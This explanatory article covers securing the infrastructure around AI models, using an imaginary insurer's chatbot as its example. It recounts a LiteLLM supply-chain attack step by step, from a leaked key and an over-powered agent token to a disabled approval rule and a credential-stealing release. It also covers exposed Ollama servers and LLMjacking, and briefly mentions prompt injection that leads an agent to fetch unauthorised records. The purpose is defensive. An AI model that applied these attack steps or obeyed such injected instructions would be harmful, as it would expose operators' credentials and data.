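# Securing the whole system around an AI model: inference servers, model files, software dependencies and logs

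## What does an AI deployment consist of?

An AI deployment is everything needed for a person to send a model a question and get an answer back. A stored model consists mostly of its *weights*, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. A program has to load the weights, another program usually decides who may send questions, machines have to run both programs, and the system should keep logs. Securing the deployment means protecting all of these parts, plus the files and accounts they depend on. This is separate from *model hardening*, which is training or filtering that makes the model itself resist harmful or manipulative inputs.

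The running example is an imaginary insurance company with a chatbot for its staff. For most questions, the chatbot uses an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, on machines the company controls. For harder questions, the company pays an outside provider. A claims handler asks the chatbot how many days of leave they have left.

### One request, from question to log entry

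The question goes first to the *application*, the code behind the chat page, which the company's programmers wrote. The application puts the company's standing instructions and the earlier conversation in front of the question. The whole text is the *prompt*. The application sends it onward together with a *credential*, which is a password, key or token that proves to a system who is calling and what they may do. (In the chatbot: the key that the application presents with every prompt.)

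The next stop is the *gateway*, a program between applications and model providers that routes requests and holds the providers' keys. The company uses LiteLLM, which gives applications a single address for more than 100 providers. The application never sees the providers' real keys. Instead, the gateway issues it a "virtual" key with its own budget and list of permitted models. According to LiteLLM's *Life of a Request*, the gateway first looks up the virtual key, checking a fast cache and then a database, and confirms that the key is within its budget. It then compares the traffic with rate limits for the key, the user, the team and the whole server. Next, a router picks one of the running copies of the requested model. If that copy fails, the router tries another, and if they all fail it can fall back to a different model. This fallback matters for privacy because, if the company has set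 it to the outside provider, a prompt meant for the company's own machines will go to that provider.

In this case the company runs its own *inference server*, the program that loads a model and computes its answers. The network address at which the server accepts requests is the *inference endpoint*. The company uses vLLM, and vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes how it works. One process receives the request and cuts the text into *tokens*, the short, numbered pieces that the model works with. A second process decides which of the waiting requests to compute next. Worker processes, one for each GPU (a chip that does the arithmetic), then run the tokens through the weights to produce new tokens, which the server turns back into text and streams to the caller. A machine with four GPUs runs six processes in all.

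The weights stay in GPU memory for as long as the server runs. At two bytes per weight, a model with 405 billion weights needs roughly 810 gigabytes. vLLM's developers give the example of splitting such a model across sixteen GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so each GPU loads only about 50 gigabytes of weights.

But the handler's leave balance is in the personnel database, not in the weights, and the model can get at it only through a *tool*, a function that the application makes available to the model. Many applications connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains as follows. A tool server advertises each tool with a name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of the inputs it accepts. The model reads the descriptions, selects a tool and writes a structured request. Ordinary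 software turns the request into a database call, and the result comes back as more text for the model to continue from. So one question from the handler can mean two or more trips through the gateway and the inference server. The software also needs a credential for the personnel database. The model doesn't need to see that credential, but its output determines when the software uses it.

Before the model's answer reaches the handler, it may pass through a *guardrail*, a filter that can block it, rewrite it or make the model try again. The handler may therefore not see the model's original answer.

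The log entry comes last. In LiteLLM's design, the gateway returns the answer first and logs the request afterwards in a background task, so that nobody has to wait for a database. The gateway's log shows the cost, duration, team, key and model for each request. Other logs in the deployment may hold far more. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) lists prompts, outputs, retrieved documents, tool calls and user ratings among the things that operators capture, and notes that some of this material is reused in later training and testing.

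Nearly every hop on this route crosses a *trust boundary*, a line between parts of a system that warrant different levels of trust. In the chatbot, one such boundary separates the application from the handler's browser, which could send anything. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* also gives the examples of boundaries between the public internet and a private network, and between separate processes or containers. Calls across a boundary often need checks on who is calling and what that caller may do. The receiving side may also have to treat the data as untrusted until it has validated them. *CWE-501*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, explains that when a program puts trusted and untrusted data into the same structure, programmers start to trust data that nobody has checked. A prompt mixes data in this way, since the company's instructions,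 the handler's question and the text from the database all reach the model as one sequence of tokens.

### Where the parts came from

The company wrote the application, but almost everything else in the deployment came from others, and one can trace each piece back to its origin.

The inference server's disk holds the *model artefact*, the set of files in which a model is distributed: the weights, a configuration file, the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, templates for laying out a conversation, and sometimes code that helps load the rest. An engineer at the company downloaded the chatbot's files from the Hugging Face Hub, a *model hub*, which is a website where developers publish models for others to download. The Hub holds over two million models, according to Hugging Face, each in a folder that keeps its earlier versions. The engineer can request an exact version by its identifier,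 or the developer's latest version under a label such as "main". If the engineer uses a label, two downloads a week apart may bring different files.

A developer trained the model and uploaded it to the hub, often starting from another developer's work. Many published models are someone else's model with further training, a merger of several models, or a *quantized* copy, which stores the numbers less precisely to save memory. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a quantized copy often has the same name as the original although its numerical behaviour is different. They also distinguish scripts and configuration files, which an engineer can read to work out what they will do, from weights, which nobody can interpret that way.

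The server program began as source code that people wrote and reviewed. A *build* then turned the source into a package, a file ready for installation, and the project published it in a *package registry*, a service that matches package names to files. In the chatbot example, the company's installer requests "vllm" from the registry PyPI, the Python Package Index, and receives a file. The *Build* terminology in SLSA, an industry specification for supply-chain security, describes the name as changeable and the file as fixed. To release a new version, the publisher has the registry point the name at a new file. Anyone who can change where the name points controls which file people get when they request it.

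Software teams usually test, build, sign and publish software through a series of automated steps called a *release pipeline*. For example, when a programmer changes the chatbot's chat page, the pipeline tests the change, builds a new version and publishes it for the company's servers to run. The output is often a *container image*, which bundles the program with everything it needs to run. Teams commonly build one image on top of another, and Cesarano and Monperrus observe that there may be no single list of everything the resulting image contains.

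Those contents can be very large, because packages depend on other packages, which have dependencies of their own. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects that organisations demonstrably use in production. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, and including indirect dependencies brings the total to 11,508 packages, with about 392 million lines of code. For every line in the 48 projects, dependencies add nearly four more. The stack includes software for collecting data and training models, so the insurer's chatbot would need only part of it. But the count omits some things that every deployment relies on, such as GPU drivers, and it includes only the direct dependencies of components written in C and C++.

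All the people and organisations on this backward path, with the code, data, weights and build steps they contribute, make up the deployment's *supply chain*. At each step someone or something holds a credential:

| Holder | Credential | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Claims handler | Company login | The chat page |
| Application | Virtual key | The gateway, up to a budget |
| Tool server | Database password | Personnel records |
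| Gateway | Providers' keys | The company's paid accounts with outside model providers |
| Inference server | Read token for the model hub | Downloads, including the company's private models |
| Model developer | Write token for the model hub | The files that everyone else downloads |
| Package maintainer | Registry token | New releases under the package's name |
| Company's release pipeline | Keys to registries and production machines | The software that the company's servers run |
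| Administrator | Administrator login | Machines, settings and logs |

The damage a lost credential can do depends on its scope and lifetime. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes read tokens, write tokens and "fine-grained" tokens, which give access only to particular models. It recommends fine-grained tokens for production and a separate token for each use. An ordinary PyPI token works until someone notices a problem and revokes it. PyPI can instead issue a token that expires after 15 minutes if the build service confirms the pipeline's identity. A thief can still use this token before it expires, and the publisher has to trust the build service.

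### Hashes and signatures

A name can point to different files at different times, so engineers identify a file by its *hash*, a short, fixed-length fingerprint that a standard calculation produces from the file's data. *Digital Fingerprint*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that changing a single bit of the input produces a completely different hash. In the chatbot example, the engineer records the hash of the weights on the day the company tests them, and the server compares it with the hash of the files it is about to load. Hashes can also make later changes to a log visible.

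A matching hash shows that two files are the same, but not who made them. A *digital signature* proves that the holder of a particular private key approved particular data. The signer uses the private key, which stays secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In the chatbot example, the model's developer signs the weights, and the company checks the signature with the developer's public key before loading them. NIST's *digital signature* entry lists authenticity and integrity among the things a signature protects, and says that it does not protect confidentiality. Signing a file doesn't hide its contents or show that they are harmless.

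### What there is to protect

Security people usually sort harms under confidentiality, integrity and availability, the objectives in NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*. These terms are easier to understand when applied to a particular thing, such as a chatbot's weights, prompts or logs.

*Confidentiality* means that only people with permission can see the information. This hardly matters for the weights of a model that anyone can download, but it matters a lot once the company has trained its copy further on customers' claims. For prompts, it means that a colleague can't read the handler's question about, say, sick leave. The logs may contain the same question with a name and a time attached, so they need at least as much protection as the prompts.

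*Integrity* means that nobody improperly alters or destroys the information. The weights in memory should be the ones the company tested. A prompt should reach the model without anyone adding a sentence or removing one of the company's instructions along the way. A log should record what happened, with no missing or invented entries.

*Availability* means people entitled to use something can use it when they need it. The inference server should be able to reload its weights after a restart even if the developer has withdrawn the model from the hub, which is one reason for the company to keep its own copy. The handler's prompt should get computing time without waiting behind a stranger's. An investigator should be able to open last month's logs.

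A deployment can lose confidentiality, integrity or availability while keeping the other two. If a thief copies the weights, for example, they are no longer confidential, but the files are unchanged and every hash still matches. Protecting one property can also weaken another. Spare copies of the logs protect against deletion, but each copy is another place where someone might read them.

### Three attackers

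Whether a defence works depends on which attackers it has to stop. The attackers below start with different kinds of access, and an attacker can gain more. For example, someone who starts with no access but obtains an administrator's password can then do whatever the administrator can.

The *outsider with network access* has no company account or credential but can send messages to an address where some part of the deployment is listening. If the inference endpoint is on the public internet, the outsider could be anyone. If it is only on the office network, the outsider has to get onto that network first, perhaps through an infected laptop. Yang and colleagues say that people now routinely expose model servers directly to untrusted networks, and that many of these people are individuals or small teams with little security expertise.

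Another threat is the *supplier with a stolen account*. The supplier is honest, but an attacker has taken the model developer's write token or the package maintainer's registry token. The attacker doesn't need access to the insurer's network and only has to publish an altered file under a name the insurer already trusts, then wait for the insurer's installer to fetch it. SLSA lists compromised accounts as one way code can change after its security checks are complete.

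The *insider with administrator rights* is an employee or contractor whose job includes running the machines. SLSA defines an insider threat as an authorised person making an unauthorised change. At the insurer, such a person could copy the weights, read prompts in transit, edit the setting that selects the gateway's model, and then delete the log entries on any machine under their control. A login check would not stop them, because their login is genuine.

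## Why is a hardened model not enough?

Suppose the insurer's engineers spend a month trying to make the chatbot's model misbehave. They send it thousands of harmful or manipulative prompts, train it further on the ones that worked, and repeat this until it refuses nearly all of them. They now have good evidence about the model, but it comes from one set of weights, running under one set of programs, with prompts arriving by one route. What the company wants to know is how the chatbot will behave in production next month. To get there from the test results, it has to assume four things:

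1. *Interface*: requests reach the model only by the intended route, through the login, the standing instructions and the guardrail.
2. *Weights*: the server loads the weights that the engineers tested.
3. *Code*: the programs around the model, from the gateway to the tokenizer, are the ones the company meant to run.
4. *Records*: the logs, version numbers and build records that the company uses to check all this are true.

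The premise about records differs slightly from the others because a false log entry doesn't change the chatbot's answers. It leaves the company unable to tell whether the right weights and code are running or who is sending the prompts.

Even if all four premises hold, the model can fail on a prompt that no tester thought of. If one of them is false, the company has lost its reason for expecting good behaviour, though the model may still behave well.

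### What hardening can't reach

Hardening works on the model's weights and the text that passes through the model. It does not affect who sends the text, which file the server reads at startup, or what other programs on the machine are doing.

A model receives the same tokens whether a claims handler or a thief types a question, so it cannot distinguish them by the text alone. Hardening still helps, because the model may well refuse a thief's harmful request. But much of what a thief wants is harmless in itself, such as computing time at someone else's expense or a look at what a private model has learned. A caller who reaches the inference server directly also writes the whole prompt, including the part where the company's standing instructions should be, and skips any guardrail in the application or the gateway.

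Training a model to resist malicious prompts does not control who can call it. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025), an employee at Elon Musk's AI company xAI left a key in public code on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. GitGuardian, a firm that searches public code for leaked credentials, found that the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models. Some appeared to have been trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian warned the employee on 2 March 2025, but the key still worked on 30 April.

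Attackers can also get past the login check without a leaked key. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* describes a flaw in older versions of LiteLLM that let callers reach the tools behind the gateway by sending any string in place of a valid key. Wiz, a cloud security company, saw attackers trying this on exposed servers.

Hardening protects the weights even less, because training stores the refusals in the weights. An attacker who swaps the file also removes the refusals. Asking the model whether it is the one that passed the tests doesn't help, because the loaded weights produce the answer, and an attacker can train a replacement to give the right one. The tested model can also be replaced without an attacker. If the insurer's gateway falls back to an outside provider, or an engineer downloads a quantized copy under the original's name,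 the test results describe a different model from the one answering the questions.

Attackers can also target the code around the model. A tampered gateway can add a sentence to every prompt, and a tampered application can rewrite an answer after the model produces it. Malicious code on the machine can also copy passwords from the disk without using the model, so the model never receives a prompt it could refuse.

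Ordinary programs write the logs and administrators can often edit them, so a model's good behaviour doesn't make them more reliable. Even an accurate log can do harm if it records too much. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported a bug in its gateway. When a customer's own guardrail returned the whole request, the gateway copied it into its logs, including the caller's key in plain text. Administrators with access to the spending logs could read the key, as could anyone with access to the company's system for tracing requests. LiteLLM gave the duration of the problem as "unknown". Anyone who found a key could pose as its owner, and the log entries under that key would then no longer show who had made the requests.

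### The LiteLLM compromise of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's own release pipeline built, signed and published version 1.107.0 of the gateway, which contained code for stealing credentials, even though the company had recently strengthened that pipeline. Attackers had used a stolen token to publish malicious versions in March. According to Park's (2026) summary, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, LiteLLM then moved its releases to a separate repository (a project's store of code and its history), switched to PyPI's short-lived publishing tokens and began signing its container images. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* adds that only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish.

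The company published its detailed account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), two days after the attack. It traces the attack back to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM added a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to the company's installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running AI agents that propose code changes on GitHub. The team soon noticed, overwrote the change and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. Overwriting the file did not remove any copies that other people might already have made, and the key kept working for 136 days.

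On 10 October the attacker used it to enter the platform. The platform's agents needed a GitHub credential to propose their changes, and the company had given them a token belonging to the owner of its GitHub organisation. A *service account*, a separate account for software with only the permissions it needs, would have been far less useful to a thief. The attacker extracted the owner's token and used it to gain full control of every LiteLLM repository. GitHub normally makes owners confirm their identity again before sensitive actions, but it treats a token of this kind as having already passed two-factor login, so the attacker did not face this check.

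Jensen and Wang don't say how the attacker extracted the token. If the attacker got an agent to reveal it, a well-hardened model might have refused. But someone with the master key would probably have had other ways to look for it.

The attacker then went after more credentials. New changes in LiteLLM's internal repositories triggered automated jobs, which sent out whatever secrets they could access. The attacker obtained the GitHub tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights and tokens for several other internal systems, and searched those systems mainly for keys to paid model providers.

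After obtaining three identities, the attacker proposed a change that looked like routine work but would have made the pipeline fetch its source code from somewhere else. The repository's strict rules about who could approve changes blocked it. The attacker then used the owner's token to turn off this protection and pushed the change through. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* reports that the build records list the substitute source as "Berri-AI/litellm", which differs from the real "BerriAI/litellm" by one hyphen.

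A release still needed someone to start it and someone to approve it. Approval normally had to come from the special account in the office, but earlier that week LiteLLM had begun letting any engineer approve a release that another engineer had started, to send out bug fixes more often. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

Keeping the rule strict would not have stopped the attack. Jensen and Wang point out that whoever held the owner's token could have relaxed or removed the rule anyway. They think the attacker used separate tokens to avoid leaving conspicuous entries in the audit log. If so, a strict rule would have made the attack easier to notice, and LiteLLM might have caught it sooner.

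The malicious version went public at about 11:40 UTC, which was 4:40 in the morning in California. LiteLLM's staff found out shortly before 13:00 and began removing it. The container images took longest, because the staff first had to wake the people who had access to the registry. Park gives the times for each channel:

| Channel | Available on 21 October (UTC) | Who could receive it |
|---|---|---|
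| PyPI | 11:39 to 13:23 | Anyone who installed LiteLLM without specifying an earlier version |
| Docker Hub (a registry of container images) | 11:46 to 14:20 | Anyone who ran the image labelled "v1.107.0", "latest", "main-latest" or "main-stable" |
| GitHub's container registry | 11:46 to 13:51 | Anyone who ran an image with one of the same four labels |

Three of those four labels can be moved from one version to another, so a company could have received the malicious version without asking for 1.107.0. LiteLLM's private registry for paying customers never carried it.

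### What the malicious version did

The attacker had put the code in files that Python, the language LiteLLM is written in, processes every time it starts. Any Python program in the same environment would therefore run the code, even if it never used LiteLLM. Python's package installer is itself a Python program, so the LiteLLM team told users to delete the malicious files by hand before reinstalling anything.

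The supply-chain security firm Socket, whose analysis Help Net Security summarises, found that the code searched for cloud logins, saved browser passwords, keys for remote access to other machines, and the login files of AI coding tools. Park's list also includes Hugging Face tokens. On a gateway with a database, the code tried to copy the tables holding the keys to every outside model provider. Socket cautions that this shows what the attackers were after but doesn't prove they got the keys from any particular gateway. The code encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own and had been registered on 13 October. Another component regularly checked for further code to download and run. Socket found none available on 21 October, but the attackers could have added some later.

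Wiz put downloads of the bad version at about 49,000. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports a belief that the attack hit "tens of thousands of users", but the download figure can't establish that. As Park notes, it includes copies fetched by mirrors and automated build caches. One machine may also download a package many times, and a single download may be installed on many machines. Socket put LiteLLM's ordinary traffic at about 23 million downloads a week. At that rate, the package would get roughly 235,000 downloads in the hour and three-quarters that the bad version was on PyPI, so most installers in that window were probably fetching some other version.

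The evidence that the thefts worked is firmer. Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen keys for Amazon's cloud, AWS, and checking which AI models they gave access to on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for selling access to models. Wiz connects this with *LLMjacking*, using or reselling someone else's access to a language model without permission. The keys came from build machines and from servers running containers. In a few victims' accounts, the attacker also listed the users, roles and access keys. The testing began about four and a half hours after the data left the victims' machines, according to Help Net Security, or after the package first appeared, according to Martin. Either way, a victim who waited until the next morning to replace their keys was too late to prevent the first attempts.

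If the insurer's gateway restarted at noon UTC and fetched the image labelled "latest", the malicious code would run as the gateway started, before any claims handler had typed a question. The thief would not need to trick the model. With the providers' keys, the thief could send prompts straight to the outside model, without the insurer's instructions or guardrail. If the machine also held a token with write access to the insurer's private models, the thief could replace the weights that the engineers spent a month hardening.

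### Which account of the attack stands

Many reports of the incident give a different explanation of how it began. On 21 October, while it was still investigating, LiteLLM said it had found an unexpected user account on an internal gateway that was open to the internet. It believed the attacker had got in there, perhaps through a recently patched flaw, and had read the engineers' GitHub tokens in the gateway's logs. LiteLLM said the tokens could have got into the logs because Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, in certain situations includes a user's GitHub token in the text of a response, which a gateway that logs responses would then store. Help Net Security, IT-Administrator and Park all repeated this explanation.

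The account in LiteLLM's original post is out of date. LiteLLM has since added a notice explaining that some of its assumptions were inaccurate or incomplete and that the text remains online as a record of the investigation. The company treats Jensen and Wang's analysis as the authoritative account. In that analysis, the owner's token came from the agent platform and the engineers' tokens came from the automated jobs, so no gateway log was involved in stealing the three GitHub tokens. The analysis is the company's account of its own failure, but it is unflattering, and its central admission is that staff knew a key had leaked and left it working.

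Given the correction, the urgent job for defenders is to revoke leaked keys and restrict what each token can do, rather than to patch the gateway and clean its logs, as the first version would have required. Tokens in logs were not the entry point in this incident, but they are a real danger, as LiteLLM's bug in March showed, and the warning about Claude Code may still be sound.

LiteLLM first said that the attacker had used a third engineer's account to delete the records of the automated jobs, which limited the evidence available to investigators. IT-Administrator specifies that the deleted logs covered both the staging pipeline, where a team tries out a release, and the production pipeline. Jensen and Wang, who trace the attack from the leaked key to the signed release, neither repeat nor withdraw this claim. The deletion is plausible, since an attacker with an owner's token would have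 had the means and a motive. But the claim rests on an account of the attack that LiteLLM itself has marked as partly wrong, so it's best treated as unconfirmed.

### Which premises failed

The premise about code failed when thousands of people who requested LiteLLM received code its developers hadn't written. The premise about the interface also failed, first at LiteLLM, where a leaked key gave access to the agent platform, and later at the victims, when the attacker tried to get into their cloud accounts with genuine credentials.

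Several of the records were accurate, but people who relied on them could still have missed the attack. The official source code for version 1.107.0 on GitHub was clean, so reading it would have revealed nothing. The signature was genuine and showed that LiteLLM's pipeline had produced the files. The build record contained the name of the false repository, which a careful reader could have recognized by its hyphen. Detecting the attack required comparing the source that the pipeline had used with the source it should have used. Records therefore have to be accurate and cover the right things, and someone or something has to compare them.

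Nobody has reported that the attacker replaced any model's weights, so October's events did not test the premise about weights. Reasons to take that premise seriously have to come from other evidence.

### Is this just ordinary IT security?

The weaknesses around a model are largely ordinary security problems, which hardening the model does not fix. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* describes an attack that required no AI and calls the way in "ordinary": a master key in a public repository, a token with far too much power, and a release check that the company had loosened that same week. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* describes two critical flaws in LiteLLM's gateway. One let a user with read-only access take over the whole gateway, and the other let any user redirect its requests and capture the providers' keys. Researchers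 at the security company Check Point said that both flaws belong to well-understood classes of error, with established ways of preventing them.

But the argument doesn't depend on the attacks being new. If a stranger has the gateway's keys, however they got them, the tests of the model no longer describe the deployed system. The objection does make a useful point about who should fix the problem and with what tools. An AI team shouldn't invent its own methods for revoking keys when security departments have had good ones for decades.

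Even ordinary security problems can go unfixed after someone has identified them. LiteLLM's staff knew about the leaked key in May, only months after they had rebuilt their release process because of an attack on the same product. GitGuardian told xAI's employee about the leaked key, but it stayed valid for two more months. In both cases the fix was well known and easy.

An AI deployment differs from other business software more in degree than in kind. Li Zhao, a consultant at the security company Black Duck, told ITPro that organisations should examine gateways as closely as the systems that manage their employees' identities, because gateways hold so many credentials. Stolen access to a model is also immediately valuable because computing time is expensive, and October's attacker went looking for such access within hours. Agents hold credentials too, and they act on text they receive from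 elsewhere. When a company suspects tampering, its engineers can read a suspicious program but not a file of weights, and an ordinary security department may have no routine for dealing with this.

### Isn't manipulation through prompts the harder problem?

Hardening the model is probably the harder research problem. Operators can revoke a leaked key, but nobody has an equivalent fix for manipulative prompts, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of the texts an attacker might send. If the question were where to assign the next hundred researchers, this would be a strong reason to assign them to the model.

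Attackers gain nothing by choosing a harder way into a company's chatbot. Mateo Rojas-Carulla, who heads research on AI agent security at Check Point, says in Cybernews' *Hackers could steal OpenAI, Anthropic keys through LiteLLM bugs* that they will go for the layer that gives them the most access for the least resistance. He also thinks the industry has concentrated mostly on securing models, and that infrastructure matters equally. Check Point sells security products, so it has an interest in companies believing this, but the events of October fit his description well. If a company makes its model harder to manipulate but leaves the rest of the system as it was, a sensible attacker will spend less time on the model.

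Few direct comparisons exist between the damage from attacks on infrastructure and the damage from attacks on models. In ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, Cory Michal, the security chief of the software company AppOmni, called the March attack one of the more serious recent incidents involving AI tools because it went beyond abuse of a model's behaviour or prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model will read) and led to stolen credentials and lasting control of the affected machines. One expert's judgement of one incident doesn't show that attacks on infrastructure do more harm overall, and a prompt attack on an agent with broad permissions could also do a lot of harm.

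Hardening a model and securing the system around it also depend on each other. Every defence against manipulative prompts consists of trained weights or filtering code, and works only if the server is running those weights and that code. But the chatbot can still do harm when the login, weights, gateway and logs are all as the company intended. For example, a claims handler might paste in a customer's letter containing a hidden instruction, which leads the model to use its database tool to fetch records it shouldn't.

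The agents on LiteLLM's agent platform used a token that could change every repository the company had. An attacker with a leaked key took that token in October. Someone might also have used it without logging in, by tricking an agent with a cleverly written bug report. A token that could only propose changes to one repository would have limited the damage in both cases, and the company could have issued one without first solving the problem of manipulative prompts.

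## Why can strangers use so many inference servers?

Thousands of inference servers have no login, so anyone who finds their addresses can use them. The attacker who got into LiteLLM's systems in October, by contrast, needed a stolen key.

### How a private server becomes public

Most of the evidence concerns Ollama, a free program for downloading open-weight models and running them on one's own computer. Suppose one of the insurer's programmers installs it on a laptop to try out a model. According to SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, Ollama by default accepts connections only at the laptop's *localhost* address, which only programs on the laptop can reach. Ollama has no login, but it hardly needs one in this setup, since anybody who can send it a prompt is already using the laptop.

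Then a colleague wants to try the model too. The programmer changes one setting so that Ollama listens on all of the machine's network addresses. On an office laptop, this probably opens the server to the office. On a rented cloud machine with a public address, the same change can open it to the whole internet. There is still no login, and according to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed*, Ollama doesn't warn the person making the change. (LeakIX is a service that scans the internet for exposed systems.)

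People can also open a server by accident. Many run Ollama in Docker, a program for running container images, and Ollama's example for Docker makes the server reachable from other machines. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, warns that Docker's traffic bypasses ufw, a common Linux firewall. An administrator who has blocked Ollama in ufw may therefore wrongly believe that the server is closed.

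Gateways can be open too. Zenity Labs points out that LiteLLM listens on all network addresses by default and accepts any key unless the operator has set a master key. Many operators set one but keep the default placeholder, which attackers know to try.

Ollama's users have been asking for a built-in login since October 2023, and several have written the code for one. The maintainers have rejected these contributions or left them pending. They say that operators want different kinds of login and can get them by putting an existing program in front of Ollama. LeakIX replies that most users just want the model to work and will never set up a second program. It compares Ollama with MongoDB, a database that also used to ship without a login. In January 2017, attackers wiped more than 27,000 MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms, and MongoDB eventually changed its defaults. LeakIX's argument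 is stronger, because the maintainers' solution depends on a step that thousands of operators have skipped.

### What an anonymous caller can do

If the insurer's inference server ran Ollama and were open in this way, a stranger could read the list of installed models and send them prompts. The company would pay for the computing, and the prompts would reach the models without the company's standing instructions or guardrail.

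The stranger could also change what is on the server. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, a 2026 post on the blog Insecure Stack, describes a test on the author's own server in which one request, sent without any credential, deleted a model. Callers can also fill the disk with new models or create a model with their own instructions. If a stranger replaced the chatbot's model with an altered one of the same name, claims handlers would get the altered model's answers with no sign of the change. LeakIX adds that callers can copy weights off the server, which would matter a great deal if the insurer had trained the model on customers' claims.

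The danger from connected tools is harder to judge. SentinelLABS found that 48% of the Ollama servers it observed advertise tool-calling, which means that a model can write requests for tools. With Ollama, the caller sends a description of the tools along with the prompt, and the caller's own software runs them. SentinelLABS describes tool-calling as the ability to run code and reach other systems, but this goes too far because the label doesn't show that the server is connected to anything else, such as a personnel database.

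Strangers can reach tools where an operator has exposed the tool server or the application around the model. The MCP standard doesn't require a login, as Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* notes, so anyone who can connect to an open tool server may be able to list its tools and call them. Intruder, a security company, reports in The Hacker News that it found more than 90 open installations of platforms for building AI agents, in government, finance and other sectors. On one, visitors couldn't read the stored passwords and keys but could use the tools connected to those credentials.

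An open server can also expose its owner's paid account. Cornelißen describes a November scan in which the security company Rapid7 found that 79% of open Ollama servers listed at least one "cloud" model, which runs on Ollama's computers instead of the owner's. If the server is signed in, a stranger could use the owner's account. Rapid7 couldn't tell how many servers were signed in, because it only read their model lists and didn't send any prompts.

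### Why the counts differ

Published counts of open servers range from a few thousand to 175,000. Mysterium VPN's count, reported in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026), is one of the broadest. It covers AI endpoints in general, while the other counts in the table cover only Ollama.

| Source | Date | Number | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS, with Censys | January 2026 | 175,108 | Hosts seen at least once in 293 days |
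| *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* | April 2026 | Over 25,000 | Hosts listed in Shodan, a search index of internet-connected machines |
| Intruder, in The Hacker News | May 2026 | 31% of about 5,200 | Servers that listed a model and answered the prompt "Hello" |
| LeakIX | 2026 | 12,269 | Servers with no login |
| Mysterium VPN, in Paganini | September 2026 | 36,769 | AI endpoints, of which 2% had an HTTP login gate |
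| Rapid7, in Cornelißen | November 2026 | 7,675 | Open servers in a scan on one day |

The largest number, 175,000, is a running total. SentinelLABS saw 36% of its hosts only once, while about 23,000 persistent hosts accounted for three-quarters of its observations. Home internet providers also sometimes change their customers' addresses, so one laptop may count as several hosts. The number open on any given day was probably much closer to 23,000 than to 175,000.

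The Shodan figure is 22 times the 1,139 hosts that the same search found in September 2025, but better detection may explain most of the rise. SentinelLABS and Censys were watching their 23,000 persistent hosts during 2025, so Shodan was probably missing the great majority of them. The Insecure Stack post says that Shodan has got better at recognising Ollama, but that this is unlikely to explain so large a rise. Censys' own count is better evidence of growth. It shows that exposed AI tools rose by more than 60% in nine months (Underhill, 2026, *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*).

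Intruder looked for servers in the public logs of website certificates, which would leave out most machines that have no certificate. About 1,600 servers answered its greeting. The other 69% may have required a login, but they may also have failed to load the model or taken too long to respond, so they can't all be counted as protected. Mysterium VPN's 2% covers only servers with an HTTP gate, so it may understate how many were protected. Some of the other 98% may have had a login page or checked keys in the application.

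These counts also mix up three properties. A server is *reachable* if it responds to connections from the internet. It is *unauthenticated* if it carries out requests from callers who present no credential. It is *exploitable* if it has a flaw that lets an attacker do something the open interface doesn't allow, such as running a program on the machine. All of LeakIX's 12,269 servers were unauthenticated, but only about 1,000 (8%) ran a version with a particular serious flaw.

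TechRadar's *Over 175,000 publicly exposed Ollama AI servers discovered worldwide* says that all the hosts SentinelLABS found were open to anyone without a password. SentinelLABS says only that such systems often lack authentication. It gives no figure, but the share is probably high because Ollama has no login of its own. The number of unauthenticated servers matters most for LLMjacking, because a stranger can use up these servers' computing time without exploiting any flaw.

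### Who uses the open servers

The security company GreyNoise runs *honeypots*, decoy systems that record whatever strangers send them. Its imitation Ollama servers recorded 91,403 "attack sessions" between October 2025 and January 2026. Two addresses produced 80,469 of them in eleven days, mostly by sending "hi" or asking how many states the United States has. GreyNoise believes a professional group was making a list of gateways that would give it access to paid models. A second campaign tried to make the servers contact outside addresses, and GreyNoise thinks security researchers or bug hunters were probably behind it.

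The 91,403 sessions show that someone was looking hard for open models. They don't represent 91,403 attackers, and none was a break-in at a real company. IT Brew quotes Didier Stevens of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, who saw many of the same queries and wrote that the aim was "Not necessarily to exploit them, but to use them."

Strangers find new servers quickly. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes an experiment in which a researcher made a cheap miniature computer look like a powerful AI server. The search engine Shodan listed it within three hours, and the first probes for AI services arrived an hour later. In the last week of the month-long experiment, visitors tried to use the supposed model 175 times. Requests over the month included an erotic novel and help with a microprocessor's documentation.

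Rapid7's scan gives better evidence of harm, because it covered servers with real owners. The model lists on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers (54.8%) contained signs that a stranger had been there. For example, 1,817 servers held a model that someone had loaded from a bare numerical address, and 3,091 held markers, some of which included the server's own address. Some markers dated from June and were still there in November, so the owners apparently hadn't noticed them for months. A marker proves that someone could give the server commands, but it doesn't show who did or whether they took anything.

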